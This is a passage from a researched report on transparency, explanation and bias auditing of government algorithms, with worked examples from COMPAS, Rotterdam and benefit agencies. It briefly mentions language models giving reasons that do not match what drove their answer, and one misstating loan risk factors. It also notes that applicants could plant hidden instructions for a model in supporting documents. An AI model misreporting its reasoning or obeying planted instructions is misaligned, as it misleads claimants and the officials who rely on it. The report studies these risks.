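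Ana's agency would have the same freedom. It could compare her only with applicants who also declare about €900. The average score in that group is 0.09, so her income would now contribute nothing and her moves would contribute the remaining 0.22. An agency worried about a complaint over its treatment of low-paid people could send her this version, and every number in it would be correct.

Some explanation methods are also inaccurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested several on a health model that can be read directly, so the true importance of each factor was already known. A version of SHAP came closer to the true ranking with more samples, but LIME missed four or five of the ten strongest factors however many samples it had.

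Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, applied the same explanation method to different models. Across 24 datasets, pairs of models that made the same predictions had substantially different explanations about 35% of the time. In one example, two models both rated a defendant high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. Both explanations can be accurate, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. The reasons given to a defendant therefore depend partly on which software the court bought.

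An explanation could also hide discrimination, which is more worrying. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that SHAP can spread the contribution of a protected characteristic across factors correlated with it. A claimant's letter might then attribute an effect to postcode and family size when it is largely due to ethnicity.

### The case for readable models

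In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that governments should avoid these problems by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

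She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. COMPAS, a tool used in American courts, relies on more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well. Having more factors to enter also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, nearly three-quarters of forms will contain at least one.

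Later work gives her a good deal of support for data in rows and columns, the kind agencies mostly hold. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data but lose accuracy where complicated interactions dominate. Boosted trees, which are harder to read, generally do better than neural networks. In credit scoring, Pratama and Tseng describe the advantage of tree-based models over a simple regression as material but not overwhelming. Readable models are therefore sometimes less accurate, and COMPAS may be an unusually favourable example.

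*No silver bullet* raises a different objection, that nobody has rigorously defined an interpretable model. This seems right. A points score with 200 lines is readable in principle, but Ana would get lost in it and might still need someone to pick out the three lines that mattered.

A sensible rule would require the agency to build a readable model first and publish how many more errors it finds using the complex one. If 100 checks turn up 42 errors with the complex model and 40 with the readable one, I expect most claimants, and probably most auditors, would choose the readable one.

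### Why language models are a special case

Publishing the code that runs a language model reveals very little about how the model will handle a case. The code is generic, and the same program could produce an asylum summary or a poem. The output depends on billions of numerical weights, the agency's written instructions (the prompt) and the documents in the file. Even someone who had the weights would need to run the model to find out how it handles a particular interview transcript. Some researchers have tried to explain a model's output using its attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each earlier word, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rejects attention weights as explanations.

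A model will always generate reasons for its answer when officials ask, but those reasons may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Suppose a model recommends refusing an asylum claim and cites inconsistent dates. If an auditor changes only the applicant's nationality and the recommendation switches to approval, the dates can't have been the whole reason.

A language model can also misstate reasons that another program supplies. Pratama and Tseng calculated the four factors that mattered most in a loan application, and whether each raised or lowered the risk, then had a language model turn them into a few sentences. In the case they audited, the model described three risk-lowering factors as risk-raising. This was a single case with a very small model, so a current one would probably make the mistake less often. Still, checking the text against the figures before anyone relies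 on it, as Pratama and Tseng propose, is easy and suits any model.

Agencies can disclose useful information about a language model, such as the prompt, the model version, the share of outputs that staff check and the share they find wrong. The Home Office's finding that 9% of its pilot summaries were inaccurate or incomplete is more useful to an asylum lawyer than source code. If the agency also keeps the inputs and outputs, an auditor can rerun old cases with one detail changed.

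### When is secrecy justified?

Agencies and their suppliers defend secrecy mainly by arguing that disclosure would expose trade secrets, compromise privacy or security, or let people game the tool. Cofone and Strandburg advise against accepting the gaming and trade-secret arguments at face value, since an agency that wanted to hide a bad tool would make them too.

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as strategic behaviour that gets people results they shouldn't get. Correcting a false record or becoming eligible is therefore not gaming. The risk of gaming depends on whether people can change a factor the tool uses, whether they can do so without changing what that factor is supposed to measure, and whether the agency would notice.

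The clearest case of harm from disclosure is in Colombia. From 1994, local officials interviewed households and used a formula to give each a poverty score from 0 to 100. Urban families with 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined records covering about 18 million people. After municipal officials learned the formula, some time after July 1997, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47. In some places, suspiciously many families had given almost identical answers in the same month, and 97% of those families scored below the cutoff.

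This large-scale gaming is weak support for keeping formulas from the public, because the people who had the formula were officials, some of whom could alter the answers. Camacho and Conover link the manipulation to local politics. The break was larger where mayoral elections were close and appeared smaller where newspapers and community organisations were stronger. Colombia later changed the formula and began checking people's answers against 34 public and private databases, according to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights group.

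A published cutoff had a much better effect on Colombian student aid. From 2014, the government paid university tuition for poorer students who scored at least 310 in the national school-leaving exam. Exam results are hard to fake, so students worked for them. By 2017, the number of poorer students scoring 348 or more was 2.3 times what the 2014 results had predicted, according to Londoño-Vélez, Rodríguez and colleagues, in *Targeting Social Assistance*. But the government had to keep raising the cutoff because it couldn't afford so many scholarships.

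Indonesia made the questions in its poverty census public but kept the formula secret. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues had the government add a question about flat-screen televisions to the census in randomly chosen provinces. Six months later, households there reported fewer televisions, but shops had sold as many as before, so some people were apparently hiding theirs. J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies* puts the drop in reported ownership at 1.7 percentage points, from 11%, and notes that it had disappeared after 18 months.

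More detail makes a tool easier to game. In a Kenyan field experiment, Björkegren and colleagues paid people if a phone app classified them as high earners. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) recounts that people who saw the exact weights generally changed their phone use in the right direction, while those who didn't often got the direction wrong. The experimenters describe a partial remedy in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Models that allowed for manipulation from the start classified people more accurately than standard ones.

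Ana's agency could therefore disclose that it counts moves, because applicants can't change the address register. It has a better reason to withhold the €850 line, at least if it can't check incomes against tax records. Some details wouldn't help anyone cheat. The Department for Work and Pensions withholds how many claims its advances model scores, for example, but it is hard to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing that.

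A supplier that spent years developing a method has a reasonable interest in keeping it a trade secret so that rivals can't copy it. That may justify withholding code from the public, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could still inspect it, and the supplier has no comparable interest in hiding error rates or the legal basis for the tool. Cofone and Strandburg think that disclosing the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices is ordinarily safe too. A ministry that built its own tool has an even weaker case for secrecy because it has no competitors. Courts have begun to rule on trade secret claims, but an agency can avoid many of these disputes by making access for auditors a condition of the contract.

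**Privacy.** Training data often consists of real people's benefit, tax or immigration files, and removing names may not be enough to protect those people. In a small town, neighbours would recognise the record of a widowed father of five who moved twice last year. This is a strong reason not to publish individual records, but the agency can still describe where the data came from, which years and groups it covers, and how officials decided which cases to label as fraud. Researchers can study the records in a secure setting. Privacy is rarely a good reason to keep Ana's own data from her, unless the data would reveal something about another person, such as a neighbour who reported her.

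**Security.** An agency should not publish passwords, network details or a software flaw that it hasn't fixed. If a tool uses a language model, the exact prompt can also be sensitive, because an applicant who knew its wording might find it easier to hide instructions to the model in a supporting document. The agency could give the full prompt to an auditor and publish a summary. These risks don't apply to the list of factors in a points score, which gives nobody access to the agency's computers.

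## Does disclosure make people accept a tool?

Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, a summary of Esther Nieuwenhuizen's 2025 doctoral thesis, says it is optimistic to expect people to trust government algorithms once governments make them transparent, a view often heard in public debate. Researchers mostly test this view with vignette experiments, in which they describe an invented case, randomly vary one detail, and compare people's ratings. If one group reads a refusal letter with reasons and another reads the same letter without them, any sizeable difference between the average ratings should come from the reasons. The ratings measure trust, perceived fairness or perceived legitimacy, which are closely related but not identical.

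### Opening the algorithm or explaining the decision

An agency can give outsiders access to its algorithm, or it can explain what the algorithm did. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the two approaches in a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the added trust extended to the official as well as the algorithm. But the effects differed between the two cases, so results from an immigration office may not apply well to a welfare agency.

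Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the experiment in a different cultural setting. Explanation raised trust again, but access also mattered, unlike in the original experiment. FORRT's page on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, part of an atlas of replication studies, records the outcome as mixed. It seems fairly safe to conclude that explanation helps, but whether access does is less clear.

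The Dutch police have a tool that assesses citizens' online reports of trade fraud, such as fake web shops, according to ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021). For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen and her colleagues built a mock version and tested it in two representative surveys. In the first, 717 people saw an explanation of the procedure, the rationale, both, or neither. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the tool's recommendation.

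The second survey, of 1,005 people, added instructions on how to get the outcome they wanted. An early abstract of the work, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), called the effect "limited but real". The researchers suggest that people may trust the tool more because they see the government making an effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains.

Disclosure may affect officials more strongly than the public. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) compared how 842 top-level Finnish administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens judged automated decisions in child protection. Both groups found the decisions more legitimate when the process was transparent and when a human kept some discretion, but both effects were larger among the administrators. Officials who find a tool's documentation reassuring could therefore easily overestimate how much it will reassure the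 public.

### Reasons with nothing in them

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how little information a reason can contain and still help. They recruited 4,250 people to match the German adult population on age, gender and education, and showed them official letters about an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place near her home, and a graduate's request to take a master's degree in psychology. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

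The refusal given to the mother had five versions. One gave no reason. Another added only that the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations", which tells her nothing. A third gave the general rule about capacity at the daycare centres she chose. The last two applied that rule to her case. One said those centres were full, and the other said she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

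Participants rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7. Across all three requests, the reasons added the following number of points to the rating of a letter without any:

| What the letter gave | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The reason in this case | 0.82 | 1.22 |

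Specific reasons raised participants' ratings much more than general ones did, especially for automated decisions. Without reasons, participants rated automated decisions about 0.6 points below human ones. Specific reasons cut that gap to about 0.2, and nearly closed it in the university case.

But the empty sentence also worked. In the university case, participants who saw an official's signature rated the empty sentence as fairer than the real admission rule, and about as fair as a specific reason. The rule was much longer than those in the other two cases, and Henning and Langenbach think information overload may partly explain this result. An agency that cared only about ratings might leave the rule out of the letter.

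### An official somewhere in the process

Agencies can also reassure people by telling them that a human is involved. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about predicting violent crime, admitting pupils to a school and matching refugees with places to live. Each participant read about one of four ways of deciding and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

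| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An official, who always does a separate analysis alongside the algorithm's | 5.20 |
| An official alone | 4.89 |
| An official, who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 |

The differences are small, and all four ratings are above the midpoint of the scale. Participants preferred the first arrangement partly because they thought it would be more accurate. But accuracy doesn't explain why they rated an algorithm deciding alone as less fair than an official, since they thought the two were about equally accurate. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between an official who does all the work and one who usually accepts the algorithm's answer.

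Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. Participants considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. The gap narrowed but did not disappear among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

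An agency could take advantage of this by truthfully announcing that an official makes every final decision, even if that official spends only thirty seconds on each file.

Even a careful official may not provide the check people imagine. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuition, and that explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers may catch some of a tool's mistakes, but a fair tool would do little to correct their biases.

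### How much do people want transparency?

People can like transparency and still give it up easily. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, König, Felfeli and colleagues asked more than 3,000 Germans to choose one of two algorithms, or neither, ten times. The algorithms predicted burglaries or skin cancer. They differed in the share of cases they detected, who could inspect them, how much say stakeholders had, and what they cost each household. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much of one feature people would give up for another.

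Respondents valued transparency about as much as an extra 4 to 6 percentage points of detection. The average respondent would therefore slightly prefer a secret algorithm that predicts 15 of every 100 burglaries to a transparent one that predicts 10. In the first study, which covered only policing, respondents valued the police department's own insight into the algorithm about as much as thorough testing by independent experts, even though independent testing is far more useful to someone who suspects the department of hiding a problem.

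The respondents didn't seem to have a clear idea of what counts as good performance either. People who saw algorithms with detection rates of 5% to 15% were no more likely to reject them than people who saw rates of 85% to 95%. Telling some respondents that a human expert predicts only 2.1% of burglaries made no difference to how they valued the features. The researchers conclude that policymakers probably have considerable freedom to present an algorithm as effective.

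The choices also left out false positives, so respondents learned how many burglaries each algorithm would predict but not how often it would send police to the wrong streets. Higher detection therefore had no drawback except the household cost, which ranged from 6 to 18 euros a year. With a welfare tool, a higher detection rate often means that the agency delays a larger number of honest claimants, and people might want more transparency if they expected to be among them.

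Older British research helps explain why people place little value on transparency. In April and May 2021, the research company BritainThinks held online discussions about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing for the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Of the 36 people recruited, 32 completed the programme. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports that almost none of the participants had known that public bodies used algorithms. They thought all the information should be available somewhere, but they expected to look at it only if they had a problem. They were counting on journalists and researchers to check it for them.

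When more was at stake, the participants wanted agencies to say up front what the algorithm did, why they used it and how to ask a question. They thought the rest could go on a website. BritainThinks expected publication alone to have little effect on public trust, since few people would know to look for the information. The group was small, chosen for variety and not to represent the country, and it met before ChatGPT existed. People may know more about algorithms now, though the later Ada Lovelace Institute survey still found little familiarity with AI in welfare assessments.

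### What claimants think

Most participants in these experiments were judging tools that would probably never be used on them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) included both people who claim benefits and people who don't. In its three studies, 3,249 participants in the US and the UK weighed faster decisions against more wrongful refusals.

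The first study surveyed 987 Americans who matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claimants. Participants read that officials take eight weeks to decide an application, and then considered 36 versions of an AI program. Each version was one to six weeks faster than officials but made 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. For each one, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

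On average, respondents accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. But in all 36 versions, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI program decide, by a modest average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. Because claimants made up only 21% of those answering for themselves, the overall average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. A ministry that relied on the overall average would mostly be acting on the views of people who don't depend on the benefit.

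The researchers also had about half of the participants answer from the other group's point of view. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8.

The second study had 1,462 British participants, 48% of them on Universal Credit. Officials now took four weeks, and the AI program was up to three weeks faster. For each week saved, people accepted an increase of 5 percentage points in wrongful refusals, about twice the increase the Americans accepted. Claimants were again less willing to let the AI program decide, by an average of 5.7 points. Even when the program was as fast and accurate as officials, participants overall leaned slightly towards officials, with an average of 45.4.

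This time, the researchers paid participants 3 pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average, or at most 60 pence for all 20 guesses. Claimants' guesses were less than a point off on average, but non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon were not detectably more accurate. The payments were small, and larger ones might have made people think harder, but it isn't obvious that thinking harder would tell someone what it is like to depend on a benefit.

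Some British participants also read that claimants could appeal to an official. They believed this, but it had no significant effect on their preference between AI and officials. The Max Planck Society's summary of the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says that the information "slightly increased trust", which is more favourable than the result in the paper. Perhaps participants thought about the rent that falls due while an appeal is pending. But they read only that an appeal was possible, not how long appeals take or how often claimants win, and those details might well have changed their minds.

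Participants also said how replacing officials with each version of the program would affect their trust in the government. When they disliked a version, they usually expected to trust the government less, with correlations of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. These correlations may be partly due to people keeping their answers consistent, since they answered the two questions one after the other.

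The first two studies used ambiguous wording. Participants read that the program made, say, "5% more false rejections" than officials, but not how many officials made. If officials wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 eligible people, 5% more could mean 105 people or, read as percentage points, 150. An agency shouldn't use the 2.4 and 5 point figures to set a real tool, because nobody knows which meaning participants had in mind. The comparison between claimants and non-claimants is safer, since both groups read the same words.

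The third study fixed this. It was run in December 2024 with 800 Americans, half of them claimants. Participants read that officials take 40 working days and wrongly refuse 30% of applications, then chose between pairs of AI programs with the resulting waiting times and refusal rates spelled out. People were much less tolerant of errors here. To cut the wait from 40 days to 36, they would let wrongful refusals rise only from 30% to about 30.6%.

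Claimants cared almost as much about accuracy as non-claimants did, but only about half as much about speed, even though claimants are the ones waiting for the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. An agency that advertises its tool as fast is probably appealing more to taxpayers than to claimants.

### Trust in a bad explanation

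Suppose Ana's agency tests two letters. One cites her three moves and the other cites her income, but only the first would lead her to the mistake in the address register. Both give a specific reason, so both would probably raise trust by a similar amount. The agency would learn that people like to get reasons, but not which letter would help Ana. If even an empty sentence raises trust, higher trust can't show that an explanation is good.

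Specific reasons scored much higher than the empty sentence in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, apparently because they made a letter look more informative. Henning and Langenbach wrote all the reasons themselves and didn't vary whether they were true. A letter telling the mother that her chosen daycare centres were full would presumably have scored just as well if the centres had free places, because nothing in the letter would have shown that it was false.

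Misplaced trust can also do harm. Selten and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and others in which explanations persuaded users to follow incorrect recommendations. A claimant might similarly accept a wrongful refusal because the reason sounds sensible and miss the appeal deadline, in which case she would have been better off with a worse letter that left her suspicious.

People respond to a tool's quality when they have information about it. In Dong and colleagues' studies, willingness to let the AI program decide fell as wrongful refusals rose. An agency that publishes honest error rates for its tool next to those of its officials therefore gives people a reason to trust the tool, and that reason disappears if the tool gets worse. The German respondents had a poor sense of what counts as a good detection rate, which suggests that a single percentage would be much less useful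 without such a comparison.

Low trust is somewhat more informative than high trust. If people distrust a letter whose reasons are true and relevant, the letter may be too long or too hard to follow, and the agency can rewrite it. Openness can also improve a tool whether or not it reassures anyone, because officials take more care when they know they will have to explain the tool.

A better experiment would measure whether people trust a tool when they should. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) examined whether explanations of predictive policing make trust more appropriate, not just higher. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, scored participants on whether their judgements were correct in *Credit where credit is due* (2025), an experiment on explaining AI's role in credit decisions. A welfare agency could do the same by putting a double-counted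 move into half of its test letters, then counting how many readers spot the mistake and how many readers of the correct letters wrongly suspect one. A sentence that sounds fair but gives no information would do badly on this test.

### Invented cases and missing people

All the above results on trust and fairness come from invented cases or a mock tool. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants spent about eight minutes on the scenarios and earned $1.50, and none of them lost anything if the algorithm was wrong. A real claimant may read her letter far more carefully, or she may be so worried about money that the reasons it gives make no difference to her.

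The direction of this bias in the findings is unclear. König and colleagues expect people to care more about transparency when an algorithm has harmed them, and claimants in Dong and colleagues' studies were warier of AI. But in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, people with personal experience of a procedure rated its decisions 0.2 to 0.3 points fairer than others did. Some of them had presumably got the daycare place or university offer they wanted, which may explain the higher ratings.

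The samples also leave out some of the people these tools affect. Dong and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform, so they could not reach claimants who struggle to use a computer, who may also have the most trouble with an automated system. About three-quarters of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants had a university degree. Several scenarios concern refugees, but members of the German public judged the asylum seeker's letter. Their answers can't show whether an asylum seeker would accept it, even if they were right about how fair it was.

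The wider literature has similar gaps. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments. More than a quarter covered the United States, and only 21 dealt with public administration.

Vignette studies also measure people's reactions at a single moment, whereas trust in a real agency is shaped by years of letters, delays and news stories. Dong and colleagues point out that reports of people harmed by algorithmic mistakes increasingly shape public opinion. A claimant who remembers Robodebt may not believe even an excellent explanation.

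An agency could get much better evidence by randomly sending claimants one of two versions of a real letter and comparing how many in each group report an error that turns out to be real.

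## How is bias in a government tool found?

To find out whether the tool wrongly flags people like Ana more often than other people, somebody has to compare results for whole groups. Ana can't learn this from a letter, however good it is. The comparison requires data on whom the tool flagged, whose application really contained an error, and who belongs to which group. Agencies seldom publish the first two, and many don't record the third.

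### Where bias comes from

Bias can enter through the target, which is the outcome an agency chooses for a model to predict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has historically chosen whom to audit with an algorithm that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. A model that predicts how much money is lost could be equally accurate but select different people. Suppose a low-paid claimant has a 90% chance of a $200 error and a business owner has a 30% chance of a $10,000 error. The first model would select the claimant, who is more likely to have made an error, while the second would select the business owner, whose expected error is $3,000 compared with the claimant's $180.

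Past enforcement is another source of bias, because most models learn from cases that officials already chose to investigate. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an account by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, says that Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model learned from a mixture of random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, such as one covering all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. It points out that this mixture can mislead a model even if no official meant to discriminate. Suppose tips uncover fraud 40% of the time and random checks 20% of the time, for women and men alike. If 80 of 100 women in the data came from tips, but only 20 of 100 men did, and the rest came from random checks, the records will show 36 fraudulent women and 24 fraudulent men. The model will learn that women are riskier, although the only difference is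 how officials selected them for investigation.

Agencies often respond to worries about discrimination by deleting protected traits such as ethnicity from the data. This doesn't stop a tool from treating ethnic groups differently, because other inputs can stand in for those traits, and it makes the difference in treatment harder to see. About 20 of the Rotterdam model's 315 inputs concerned language. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) also lists neighbourhood, enrolment in language courses and several inputs related to motherhood and past partners.

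Records may also be less complete for some groups. To check whether a child belongs to the person claiming a credit, the IRS relies partly on matching the parents' Social Security numbers. These numbers are missing more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS. The IRS thinks these gaps have probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers.

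The threshold also affects the gap between how often renters and homeowners are checked. If many renters score between 0.20 and 0.30 and most homeowners score below 0.15, then with a threshold of 0.25, almost everyone sent to be checked will be a renter. Ana's agency set that threshold based on its staffing budget, so a hiring freeze could change that gap even if the model stayed the same.

### Four measures of a gap

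Researchers use dozens of definitions of fairness, but four simple measures cover most disputes about government tools. Ana's agency flagged 100 of its 1,000 applications, and 58 of those flags were wrong.

| Measure | Formula | Ana's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone with a correct application | 58 ÷ 930 = 6.2% |
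| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 58 ÷ 100 = 58% |
| Wrongly flagged share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 58 ÷ 1,000 = 5.8% |

An auditor looks for bias by calculating a measure separately for each group and comparing the results. The easiest measure to get is the flag rate, the share of people the tool flags, because the auditor doesn't need to know who made errors. It is also the weakest evidence of bias, since any tool that works will flag a larger share of a group that makes more errors.

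The false positive rate is the chance that the tool flags someone who did nothing wrong, which is probably what an honest applicant cares about most. The false discovery rate is the chance that a flag is a mistake, so it is more useful to the official who opens a flagged file. The wrongly flagged share measures how heavily the mistakes fall on a community as a whole. Unlike the false positive rate, it can be calculated without knowing how many errors the tool missed.

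### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a group has *n* members and a base rate of *p*, so *pn* of them have errors in their applications. The tool's detection rate, *t*, is the share of those errors it catches, so it rightly flags *tpn* people. Its precision, *v*, is the share of its flags that are right. The total number of flags must then be *tpn* ÷ *v*, and the number of wrong flags is *tpn* × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v*. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*n* people without errors gives:

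false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this relationship to show that some fairness demands are incompatible. If a tool has the same precision and detection rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates have to differ. Here is what happens with 1,000 people in each group when precision and detection are both 0.6:

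| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People with errors | 200 | 400 |
| Rightly flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Flag rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% | 160 ÷ 600 = 26.7% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| Wrongly flagged share | 8% | 16% |

Honest people in the second group are flagged at more than two and a half times the rate of honest people in the first, even though flagged people are equally likely to be honest in both groups.

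The agency could try to lower the second group's false positive rate to 10%. To do that and still catch 240 errors in that group, it must cut wrong flags from 160 to 60. Flags would then be right 80% of the time in the second group and 60% of the time in the first, which would give officials a reason to treat flagged people from the second group with more suspicion than those from the first. If the agency instead wants 60% of flags in the second group to be right, as in the first, it can catch only 90 of the second group's 400 errors.

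Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions. In every group, a score of 0.3 should mean a 30% chance of an error. People with errors should have the same average score in every group, and so should people without errors. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human official who estimates risks.

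These results rule out perfect equality on every measure at once, but they don't imply that narrowing one gap always widens another. Suppose bad address records had given the second group 240 wrong flags instead of 160. Its false positive rate would be 40% and its false discovery rate 50%. Correcting the records would lower these to 26.7% and 40%, narrowing both gaps with the first group, and the tool would still catch every error it caught before. An agency should look for such improvements before it claims to face a trade-off.

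The proofs also take the base rates as given, but agencies estimate them from their own records. If officials investigated one group more closely, its recorded base rate may be too high, and the formula will then make an unjustified gap look inevitable.

Mathematics also cannot be used to determine which gap the law should forbid. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts studied this question for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in 2026. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports her conclusion that fairness measures can show that an algorithm selects more men than women, but not whether there is a good reason for it or which population is the right comparison. The institute now recommends that a legal expert, an expert in the field concerned and a data scientist do the analysis together.

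### COMPAS: outcomes from public records

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica, an American newsroom, didn't have the software or its formula, but it could use Florida's strong open-records laws to get the scores. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters asked the sheriff of Broward County for two years of scores and received them for 18,610 people. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records, and looked for new arrests within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above 4 as a flag.

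ProPublica published the counts for each group, from which anyone can calculate all four measures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flag rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |
| Wrongly flagged share | 22% | 14% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a medium or high score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool was unbiased because these scores correctly predicted reoffending about equally often for both groups, which is also true. ProPublica answered that this was the judges' viewpoint, and that a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal would see it very differently.

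By the formula, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and detection rate for Black defendants as for white ones, Black defendants' higher base rate alone would have given them a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The rest of the gap arises mainly because the tool, at this threshold, caught more of the Black defendants who did reoffend (72% against 52%) and in doing so wrongly flagged more of those who did not.

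A higher threshold doesn't remove the racial disparity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, there were fewer wrong flags, but Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

ProPublica left people who had not reoffended out of its data if it had less than two years of records for them, but mistakenly kept some reoffenders with equally short records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected this, and the overall reoffending rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates barely changed, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but the false discovery rates in the table are probably too low for both groups.

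A more serious weakness is that "reoffended" here means police arrested someone again and booked them into jail. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference in reoffending rates is smaller than the recorded one, and some of the flags counted as correct reflect policing as much as crime.

### Rotterdam: the model itself

In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports had the opposite kind of access, to the model but not the outcomes. Its reporters sent information requests to governments across Europe and contacted dozens of cities, but after nearly two years only Rotterdam had handed over a working model. The city used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank everyone on welfare, about 30,000 people, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. In some investigations officials only checked bank statements, while in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted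 the toothbrushes.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising each variable instead. But the source code of the web page containing the charts included the underlying records, without names. The city later said this should not have happened. Lighthouse Reports kept the records for its analysis.

Braun and colleagues ran two tests. The simple test compared how often real groups in the data scored in the top 10%. For the controlled test, they made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, left everything else alone, and scored both. Any difference between the two sets of scores must come from the gender field.

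The tests can give different results. Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's in the simple test and almost 0.02 higher in the controlled one, because other characteristics, perhaps better Dutch, partly offset the penalty in the simple test. An auditor who only counted flags would have underestimated how much the model raised scores for being a woman. Parents were over-represented by a factor of 1.7 among those flagged, but having one child raised the figure by a factor of only 1.09 when nothing else changed, so most of the gap came from other facts about parents' lives.

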